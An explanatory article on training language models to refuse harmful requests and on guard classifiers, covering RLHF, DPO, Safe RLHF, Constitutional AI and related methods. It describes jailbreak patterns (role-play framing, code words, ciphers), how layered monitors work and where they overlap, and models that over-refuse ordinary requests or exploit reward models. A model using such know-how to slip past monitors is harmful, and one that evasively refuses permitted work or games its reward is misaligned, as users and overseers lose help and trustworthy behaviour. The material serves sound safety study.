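# Training language models to detect and withhold harmful outputs

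## What it means to detect and withhold a harmful answer

Large language models are programs that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks in ordinary language. A model that can explain to a student how laboratories make vaccines also has knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The companies that offer these models try to prevent them from giving that kind of help, mainly through training. They train the model itself to decline harmful requests (refusal training). They also train a second, usually smaller model to score text as harmful or harmless, so that the surrounding software can stop a harmful answer before the user reads it. This second model is called a safety classifier, or guard model, and the model whose answers it checks is called the protected model. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use both methods together.

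### How a model answers, and how it learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, t₁ to tₙ, it computes a probability p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ) for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word answer takes about 400 of these rounds. The answer is complete only after the last round, so a service that shows text as the model produces it has already shown the opening by the time a harmful part appears. Because the software draws tokens at random, the model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

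The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. *Breaking Down the Defenses* (Chowdhury, Islam and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on language models, describes pretraining as learning the general structure of language from a large body of text, and fine-tuning as adapting the model to particular tasks with smaller sets of data. After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it receives and has no habit of refusing. During fine-tuning, developers train it on harmful requests paired with safe replies, or reward it for safe replies, until the opening words of a refusal are the most likely continuation of a harmful request. Refusal is therefore a strong tendency in the probabilities, not the result of looking up a list of forbidden topics, and it can fail when the wording of a request changes.

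### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a bookshop's AI assistant has been fine-tuned never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. It refuses when a customer asks outright. The customer then asks for a short school play in which the detective explains the case to the audience, and the assistant writes one that names the murderer. The second request resembles many harmless requests for plays and has little in common with the examples on which the assistant learned to refuse.

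Real jailbreaks follow many patterns. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the company's first published classifier system, gives very long prompts and odd capitalisation as examples. It adds that researchers described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier, and that Anthropic still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer it should withhold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed and specific harmful information. The paper singles out universal jailbreaks because one harmful answer is of little use to the kind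 of attacker it considers. A person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical weapon has many steps to get through, needs specifics throughout and cannot check the model's answers for errors.

This reasoning fits novices better than experts. An expert might lack only one piece of knowledge, which one successful jailbreak could supply. In the 2025 system card (a published safety report) for its GPT-5 models, OpenAI treated direct help to experts as a separate route to biological harm.

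The definition also leaves room for judgement. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude in February 2025, four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Anthropic counted one of the four methods as universal. It called another borderline because the participant had to feed the model parts of one answer and rework the prompt for some of the other questions.

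### A request on its way through a guarded system

Suppose someone asks GPT-5 to help make a pathogen spread more easily, perhaps using a jailbreak. OpenAI's account of its safeguards describes what happens next.

The prompt check runs before the model starts writing. A fast classifier checks only whether the text is about biology, and conversations on other subjects pass. The rest go to a slower monitor, a reasoning model that places the text in a taxonomy of biological threats, ranging from low-risk general scientific explanation to weapons work with hardly any legitimate use. OpenAI runs this two-tier check on the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

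A request that passes the prompt check reaches the protected model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusal can be partial. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse every request for help with biological weapons, but on "dual-use" topics (research with both peaceful and harmful applications), it trained the model only to leave out detailed, actionable instructions.

If the model still starts to give a harmful answer, a safety classifier can check the text as it is generated. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the classifier updates its score at every token, and the software stops the answer once the score passes a set threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with an exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt alone and then reads each new batch of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The classifier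 needs the conversation because an attacker can get the model to use code words. Anthropic's plain-language account of the system gives the example of an answer about "food flavorings" that looks innocent unless one has read the prompt, which uses the phrase to mean chemical reagents. OpenAI may take a more cautious approach with flagged users of applications that outside developers build on its models, holding back the output until its monitor has cleared it.

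Reviewing conversations afterwards comes too late to withhold an answer already given, but it can prevent the next one. OpenAI scans conversations with automated systems, has specialists in biological threats examine suspicious cases, bans users, and in extreme cases may notify the police. Such review depends on records. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to require that all traffic on models of that strength be kept for 30 days, partly so that its staff could find attacks spread over many requests. The overall arrangement of safeguards has lasted through several generations of models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for a much stronger model, again lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and detection and disruption after the fact.

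Instead of returning a refusal message for a flagged request, some systems use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers in place of the protected one, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

Many layers can stop a harmful request, but they overlap, so an attacker faces fewer independent obstacles than the number of layers suggests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that monitors flag requests the model would refuse anyway more often than requests it would answer.

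The strictness of these checks depends on a threshold that people choose. A safety classifier gives each exchange a score, and the system acts when the score is above the threshold. A harmless exchange that scores above it is a false positive, as when a nurse asks about the signs of an overdose and gets a refusal. A harmful exchange that scores below it is a false negative, or missed harm. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless exchanges, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier. OpenAI set up its GPT-5 monitors to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block safe ones. Because operators choose different thresholds, outsiders can learn little about how a service behaves from the name of its classifier. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of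 the field, recommends that operators state whether they filter prompts, answers or both, which categories of risk they cover, where the threshold lies, and what the user gets when the system rejects something.

### Where detection sits, and who supplies the training signal

These defences differ in where they act and in where their training signal comes from, two distinctions that are often merged in discussion. Chowdhury and colleagues divide defences into internal ones, which change the protected model by training it, and external ones, which filter its inputs and outputs without changing it. The training signal is the information used in training that indicates which answer is better or which text is harmful, and it can come from people or from other models. Every combination of location and signal source has been used.

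Meta used human judgments to train Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. Its developers collected adversarial prompts by hand and gathered responses from several models, and human reviewers picked the safest response to each prompt. The developers used those choices to train a reward model, which scores how good an answer is, and then trained Llama 2 to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People also supplied the training signal for a companion model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, built in 2022 to detect passages in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors wrote snippets by hand to fool this classifier.

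Models can take over most of this work. Constitutional AI, one of the methods Anthropic has used to train Claude, has a model judge answers against a constitution, a list of rules written in ordinary language. Constitutional Classifiers applies the same idea to training a companion classifier. A model writes harmful and harmless examples from such a list, and the classifier learns to tell them apart.

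| Where detection sits | People supply the signal | Models supply the signal under written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the protected model | Llama 2's safety training with RLHF | Constitutional AI, used for Claude |
| In a companion model | Redwood Research's injury classifier | Constitutional Classifiers |

Refusal training is stored in the model's weights, so it remains in place when someone copies the model to their own computer. A companion protects only the services that run it, but an operator can add one to a model it can't retrain or inspect, and can replace the companion later without changing the model.

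Actual products rarely fit in one cell. Claude has both trained refusals and classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues mixed harmless queries from human contractors into their model-written data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company uses attacker models specialised in writing jailbreaks to generate data for the protected model's robustness training, and adds separate classifiers in production.

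The linear probe is harder to classify because it works on the inside of the protected model. It is a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers computed at each token, instead of the text. Cunningham and colleagues use one to screen all traffic, since the activations already exist and reading them takes almost no extra compute. The probe still belongs with the companions, because training it doesn't change the protected model's weights or answers.

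### "Self-supervised" and "automated"

It is misleading to call the right-hand column of the table "self-supervised", as people sometimes do. Self-supervised learning strictly means learning to predict some parts of the data from other parts. In pretraining, the standard case, the next token of a text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. The text contains no such answer about harm, so that judgement has to come from outside it. A passage on purifying a chemical can read much the same in a textbook and in a weapons manual, and learning to predict its next word does not settle whether a company should withhold it.

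The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues combines supervised and self-supervised learning in a single training objective. The supervised term rewards the classifier for predicting, from the part of an answer it has read so far, whether the full answer is harmful, which requires a label for every example. The self-supervised term rewards it for predicting the next token, which requires only the text, and plays the minor role of keeping training stable.

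Automated safety training usually means that people write the rules and models produce the examples and labels. Anthropic gives the example of a constitution that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Models then write large numbers of requests and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they don't, and that distinction can serve as the label. These examples are called synthetic data because they don't come from real users. In other methods, a model compares finished answers and judges which one follows the rules better.

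Even in "fully automated" training, people have to decide what counts as harmful, and that can be slow. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution for the classifier that guards Fable 5 against misuse in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they spelled out harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then built new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier.

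## Training refusals with human feedback

In RLHF, people decide what counts as harmful by comparing responses, and tens of thousands of their choices form the training signal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic used the method on an early assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

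### Collecting attacks and comparing answers

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic hired crowdworkers through two online platforms and asked them to elicit harmful replies from the model, for instance by asking it to help plan a bank robbery. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that answer. The first batch contained 42,000 comparisons. In separate conversations, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful answer, which gave another 44,000. The researchers did not define "harmful" or "helpful" and let the workers rely on intuition.

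The developers needed data on both attacks and ordinary questions. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, because a refusal is usually the best reply to an attack and the worst reply to an ordinary question. Reward models trained on a mixture learned to handle both.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Developers assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all comparisons:

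loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose a user asks for a scam email, and a worker judges a refusal better than a finished email. The reward model gives the refusal 1.2 and the email −0.8. The difference is 2.0, so the model's predicted probability of the worker's choice is σ(2.0) ≈ 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88 ≈ 0.13. If the worker had judged the email better, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.12 and the loss 2.13, and training would have strongly pushed the refusal's reward down and the email's up.

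The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both doesn't change it, so a reward of zero has no particular meaning, and a developer can't tell from the reward alone whether an answer is acceptable.

### Optimising the language model

In the last step, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. Anthropic used 137,000 prompts from its collected data and 369,000 more that a language model had written in the same style.

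A reward model approximates what people prefer, and a language model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well without being good. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a language model against the first reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors specific to the first.

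Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model.

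This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any one prompt, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

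In the scam email example, suppose the starting model either refuses, with probability 0.70, or writes the email, with probability 0.30. The reward gap is 2 and β is 0.5, so training multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(2/0.5) = e⁴ ≈ 54.6. The odds rise from 2.3:1 to about 127:1, and the probability of the harmful answer falls from 0.30 to about 0.008. With β = 1, it would fall only to 0.055.

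For any finite reward and any β above zero, every answer that the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, because the exponential is always positive. At a probability of 0.008, a person who sends the same request 100 times has slightly better than an even chance of getting the email at least once.

In practice, the harmful answers that remain after training probably come less from this floor than from unfinished training and from prompts on which the reward model is wrong or which differ from anything in the training data. Anthropic set β to 0.001, at which the formula makes the scam email practically impossible at the optimum, but training ended long before that point. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points of reward, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was unnecessary.

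The exact solution also led to a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and put this expression into the preference loss. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. In the example, 0.5 × [log(0.992/0.70) − log(0.0078/0.30)] recovers the reward gap of 2. Somebody must still supply the comparisons, but developers can train the language model directly on them, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. The tests did not measure resistance to attack. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with much simpler implementation and more stable training.

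### RLHF against simpler safeguards

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) tested whether RLHF made models harder to attack than simpler measures did. In this Anthropic study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The workers did not know which model they were attacking.

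The plain model's prompt contained one sample conversation, just enough to make it behave like an assistant. The prompted model's contained 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For rejection sampling, the prompted model generated 16 answers at each turn, a reward model ranked them, and the worker saw only the two least harmful. The fourth type was trained with RLHF against the same reward model. Rejection sampling needs no further training of the language model but uses more compute at every turn to generate the 16 answers, whereas RLHF takes a lot of compute to train and little to run.

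Ganguli and colleagues had workers rate the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4. They also used the reward model to score every reply, and took the worst score in each conversation as the result. On the reward model's scores, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three types showed no such trend. The prompted model was barely safer than the plain one, although the same prompt had worked well in earlier tests on fixed lists of questions. Rejection sampling resisted attack best overall, though RLHF matched it on the reward model's scores at 52 billion parameters.

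The study's best-known result, the improvement with size, appears in the scores of the reward model that the RLHF models were trained to score well on, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. RLHF still reduced harm on average, though some conversations with every type of model ended badly.

Later projects built on this work. Anthropic published the attacks, and researchers at Peking University drew some of their training prompts from them. Meta used rejection sampling during training instead of in the finished product. Models now also write many of the attacks. For example, OpenAI used attacker models to write jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra.

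### Separate rewards for safety and helpfulness

Meta trained Llama 2 for safety in several stages, one of which was RLHF. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in unusual detail. Workers first wrote attack prompts and example replies that explained the risk and offered safe information. After a few thousand examples, the model often wrote more detailed safe replies than the average worker did, and Meta switched to having workers compare the model's replies.

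The developers also used context distillation to improve replies to hard attack prompts. They placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before the prompt, recorded the reply, and trained the model to give that reply without the instruction. The method sometimes made good answers vague, so they kept a new reply only when it scored higher for safety than the old one.

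Anthropic had used one reward model for both helpfulness and safety. Meta trained a separate model for each, because a single model has to learn both which answer is better and whether the prompt is an attack. The reward was the safety score if the developers had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On test data, 89% of the answers below 0.15 were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe answers.

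The safety reward model agreed with workers on 94% of pairs in which they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 55% of pairs in which they saw hardly any difference, where guessing would give 50%. Pairs with a clear difference matter most for refusal training because they often consist of a refusal and a harmful answer.

The developers used only rejection sampling for the first several versions of the chat model. They drew several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. Later they added PPO. More than 350 people, working in teams, tested successive versions by attacking them. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the number of successful attack prompts fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

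Touvron and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data, training six versions of a model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, safety scores rose steadily and the average helpfulness score stayed level, though both scores came from Meta's own reward models. The model also refused more harmless requests, which the average helpfulness score did not show. Such refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for the sweet called "Christmas Crack".

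### Harm as a constraint

Meta's developers chose by hand when safety should override helpfulness, whereas Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University let the training process find the balance in *Safe RLHF*. They asked workers to rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks trained a cost model C, in which a higher number means more harm.

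The safety marks gave the cost model something that an ordinary reward model lacks, a meaningful zero. An extra term in its loss pushed unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues could then state the goal as a constraint:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. They handled the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ ≥ 0 on the cost, so that the language model in effect trains on R − λC. Whenever the average cost is over the limit, λ rises, and when the model is safely below the limit, λ falls.

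Suppose a harmful answer has R = 3 and C = 2, and a refusal has R = 0.5 and C = −2. With λ = 0.5, the harmful answer scores 2 and the refusal 1.5, so training favours the harmful one. If the average cost is then too high and λ rises to 1, the scores become 1 and 2.5, and training favours the refusal.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and added new attack prompts after the first round. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful. For comparison, the group trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the middle weights, 1 and 2, gave worse results than the adjustable weight.

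The constraint applies to the average cost, so it can miss rare but serious harms. For example, if nine answers have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of +10, the average is −1.7, which meets the limit when d = 0. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every answer, but found that too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Their experiment also covered only single-turn conversations, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's attackers could work over several turns.

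Several later methods go beyond limiting the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF, which requires the model to meet the limit with high statistical confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. It also lists SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem with supervised learning, as DPO does for ordinary RLHF. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights.

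Training can be unstable when it alternates between updating the model and updating λ, which matters because developers release the last version that training produces. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) treats Safe RLHF and related methods as one family and modifies both updates to make training more stable.

Safe RLHF remains a common point of comparison. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), judges preferred its answers to the starting model's on harmlessness in 76.5% of cases, compared with 82.1% for the paper's new method. Ordinary PPO, trained only for helpfulness, reached 60.7%, so helpfulness and harmlessness were partly aligned in that experiment, although direct attacks put them in conflict. Much of this research uses small models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement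 Learning* (2026) used Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models to train a language model with only 70 million parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how the method would work on a leading commercial model.

### Weaknesses of the human signal

All these methods depend on people reading and judging harmful text, which is expensive. Ganguli and colleagues reported paying crowdworkers at least $60,000 for their data set, or about $1.50 per attack, and estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for safety and helpfulness together. The expense also recurs, because as the language model improves, its answers differ more from those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model becomes less accurate. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons every week.

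The work exposes people to descriptions of violence, abuse and self-harm. Anthropic warned workers in advance, let them choose their own topics, and gave reviewers of finished attacks a preview so they could skip a conversation. In a survey of these reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is only partly reassuring because the survey was optional and its 49 responses came from 15 people, all from a group the researchers kept in close contact with. Dai and colleagues' workers earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour on average and had regular meetings meant to reduce stress.

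People also disagree about what is harmful. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks in Ganguli and colleagues' study, their agreement with one another and with the attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised the score to 0.49. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers chose the same answer only about 63% of the time.

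Disagreement among workers weakens the training. If 63% of workers prefer the refusal to the scam email and 37% prefer the email, the reward gap that best fits their choices is log(0.63/0.37) ≈ 0.53 instead of 2. With β = 0.5, the probability of the harmful answer falls from 0.30 to only about 0.13.

Raters agree somewhat more when the questions are clearer. Dai and colleagues' workers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% of pairs for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Meta gave its raters written guidelines and reported much higher agreement on whether an answer broke the safety rules, 0.92 on a different statistic. But most of the Llama 2 answers in that test were safe, and agreement was lower for models that broke the rules more often.

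In technical fields, agreement among crowdworkers would not guarantee accurate labels. Ganguli and colleagues noted that crowdworkers asked the models for bomb-making instructions without necessarily knowing enough chemistry to judge the reply. A confident but useless answer may look more harmful to them than a short one that supplies the detail an attacker lacks. This problem matters most for chemical and biological weapons, where developers most want models to refuse reliably.

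Human feedback can also reward evasion. Early in Anthropic's project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data. Replies like "I can't answer that" scored very well on harmlessness and were easier to learn than useful ones. Workers had always picked the more harmful of two answers, so the model could learn what to avoid but saw few examples of a good response to an attack, such as explaining the problem with the request and trying to talk the user out of it. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, models that used rejection sampling strongly resisted attack, but this too seemed to come largely from evasive answers.

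Anthropic partly corrected its model's evasiveness by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to have workers choose the best answer instead of the worst. Meta had its workers choose the safest answer, under guidelines that asked for answers to explain the risks, but Llama 2 still refused some harmless requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with a model's, partly because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers.

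## Training refusals automatically

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues automated the judgements of harm but kept human judgements of helpfulness. OpenAI later developed methods in which a model checks individual features of an answer, compares the answer with a written policy, or estimates how much harm the answer could do. Other researchers have also automated the attacks.

### Constitutional AI

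The procedure needs a model that RLHF has made helpful but not safe, a supply of harmful requests, and a constitution. Anthropic's crowdworkers had already written 42,496 requests, and a language model wrote another 140,335 in the same style. The constitution had 16 principles, which the researchers chose ad hoc for the experiment. Many of them are slightly different wordings of the same instruction to make the answer less harmful.

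In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful model recommends an invented app. The software then adds a principle to the conversation, instructing the model to identify anything harmful in its answer. The model writes that hacking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. The software next instructs the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model now advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The software discards the criticism and the original answer, and keeps the request and the revised answer as one training example.

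The model revised each answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

Large models revised their answers almost as well without first criticizing them, and their criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated. The researchers kept the criticism step because it gives people some insight into why an answer changed.

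In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. For the wifi request, answer A might explain why hacking is wrong, while answer B also objects but adds a hint about guessing passwords. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one principle and both answers, and chooses the less harmful answer. The researchers record the probabilities it assigns to A and B. If A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.1, the label for this pair is p = 0.9.

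The reward model learns from these labels much as it would from human choices, except that the target is a probability:

loss = −p · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) · log σ(r_B − r_A)

This loss is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) = p, so a label of 0.9 trains the reward model towards r_A − r_B = log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. Labels of 0 or 1 would keep pushing the two rewards apart, and they gave much worse results.

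The feedback model judged more accurately when it wrote out its reasoning first. But the reasoning usually ended by naming one of the answers, which made the probabilities almost 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under this limit, the target gap between the two answers' scores is at most log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for any single label. Language models trained with the limit gave less extreme answers.

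The final reward model learned from 182,831 of these automatic comparisons of harm and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF. The resulting model almost never gave evasive replies and usually explained its objections. Training for too long again caused over-optimisation, in a new form. Some models became too harsh, and some added stock phrases assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

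People still wrote the principles, almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and the sample criticisms and revisions that the model imitated. They also provided all the helpfulness labels.

### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" does not define harm for the feedback model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a company needs much more detailed control over which requests its model refuses and in what style. Human raters also need precise instructions. In one of the group's experiments at OpenAI, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

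The method starts from a written policy that assigns each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal (for self-harm, for example), or an answer. The researchers break the policy down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model acts as the grader and gives the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true. Each probability has a weight wᵢ, and the weighted sum is added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

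R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

The following table applies the formula to the request for a scam email, using invented rewards and weights and assuming the grader is certain of every proposition.

| Answer | R_helpful | Refuses (weight +2) | Criticises the user (weight −1.5) | Complies (weight −2) | R_total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.6 | +2 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
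| Finished scam email | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.0 |

On helpfulness alone, the scam email would win. With the rules added, the polite refusal wins and the lecture comes second.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to model-written answers rather than setting them by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers of known quality, for example a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The fitting minimises max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better), averaged over pairs of answers. This loss is zero once the better answer in every pair scores at least one point higher, as in the table. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so the fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

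The researchers reduced human labelling to 518 answers, which they used to tune the grader's instructions. The grader has to be a capable model. The largest one judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

In blind ratings by members of the research team, 97.3% of the trained model's answers contained no forbidden content, compared with 93.6% for a model trained only for helpfulness. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.1% to 97.0%, whereas a model trained on human safety labels refused many more of them. The ratings covered only 353 prompts, so the gain in safety amounts to about a dozen answers.

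A larger test used 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. The share of answers rated safe rose from 69% to 96% when graded with the method's own propositions, and from 86% to 95% when graded with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in the training. The method clearly helped, but a grader that also supplies the training reward can exaggerate the improvement.

### Deliberative alignment

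Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards use written rules to score answers, but the model being trained is not given the rules and has to infer them from the scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to the company's o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

The process begins with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, a written safety policy, and prompts sorted by type of harm. For each prompt, the software places the relevant part of the policy in the model's instructions. The model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, also given the policy, removes poor examples.

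Before training, OpenAI deletes the policy from the instructions but keeps the reasoning that refers to it. To reproduce that reasoning, the model has to learn what the policy says. Meta's context distillation for Llama 2 worked similarly, but OpenAI also trains on the reasoning.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning improves how the model uses its chain of thought, and a reward model with access to the policy scores the results. Nobody has to label answers or write sample reasoning.

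OpenAI illustrates the outcome with a request, written in a simple cipher, for a way to take payments that the police could not trace. The o1 model decoded the text in its chain of thought, noted that the user was trying to trick it, went through the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refused. A model that answers immediately cannot work through the request first.

According to OpenAI, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. This comparison can't show how much the policy training contributed, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, also reasons before answering.

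### Safe-completions

Knowing the policy does not help a model much if the policy uses the wrong criterion. OpenAI's o3, trained with deliberative alignment, still either complied fully or refused, largely according to what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example in which o3 fully answered a technical question with possible violent uses. It refused when they requested the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

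The method OpenAI used for GPT-5 judges the answer instead of the request. It keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but teaches the model to answer in full, give general information without usable instructions, or decline with a brief reason and a safer alternative. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user was seeking instructions to whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves work, for instance, now gets a broad overview of well-known methods. A user who openly states a harmful aim still gets a refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

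During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the safety of the final answer, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a useful alternative. The question about car thieves can illustrate this with made-up scores. Detailed instructions might get h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview with advice on protecting a car might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6.

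Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores has an advantage over the weighted sum in rule-based rewards. In a sum, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh the penalty for harm, but in a product, a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero. A product can still favor a mild violation, though. An overview that includes one detail too many might get a helpfulness score of h = 0.8 and a safety score of s = 0.8, and its reward of 0.64 would beat that of the fully safe overview.

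Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The safe-completion version was safer than the other version on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and openly malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about wrongdoing, but its failures were generally less severe, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates mild violations.

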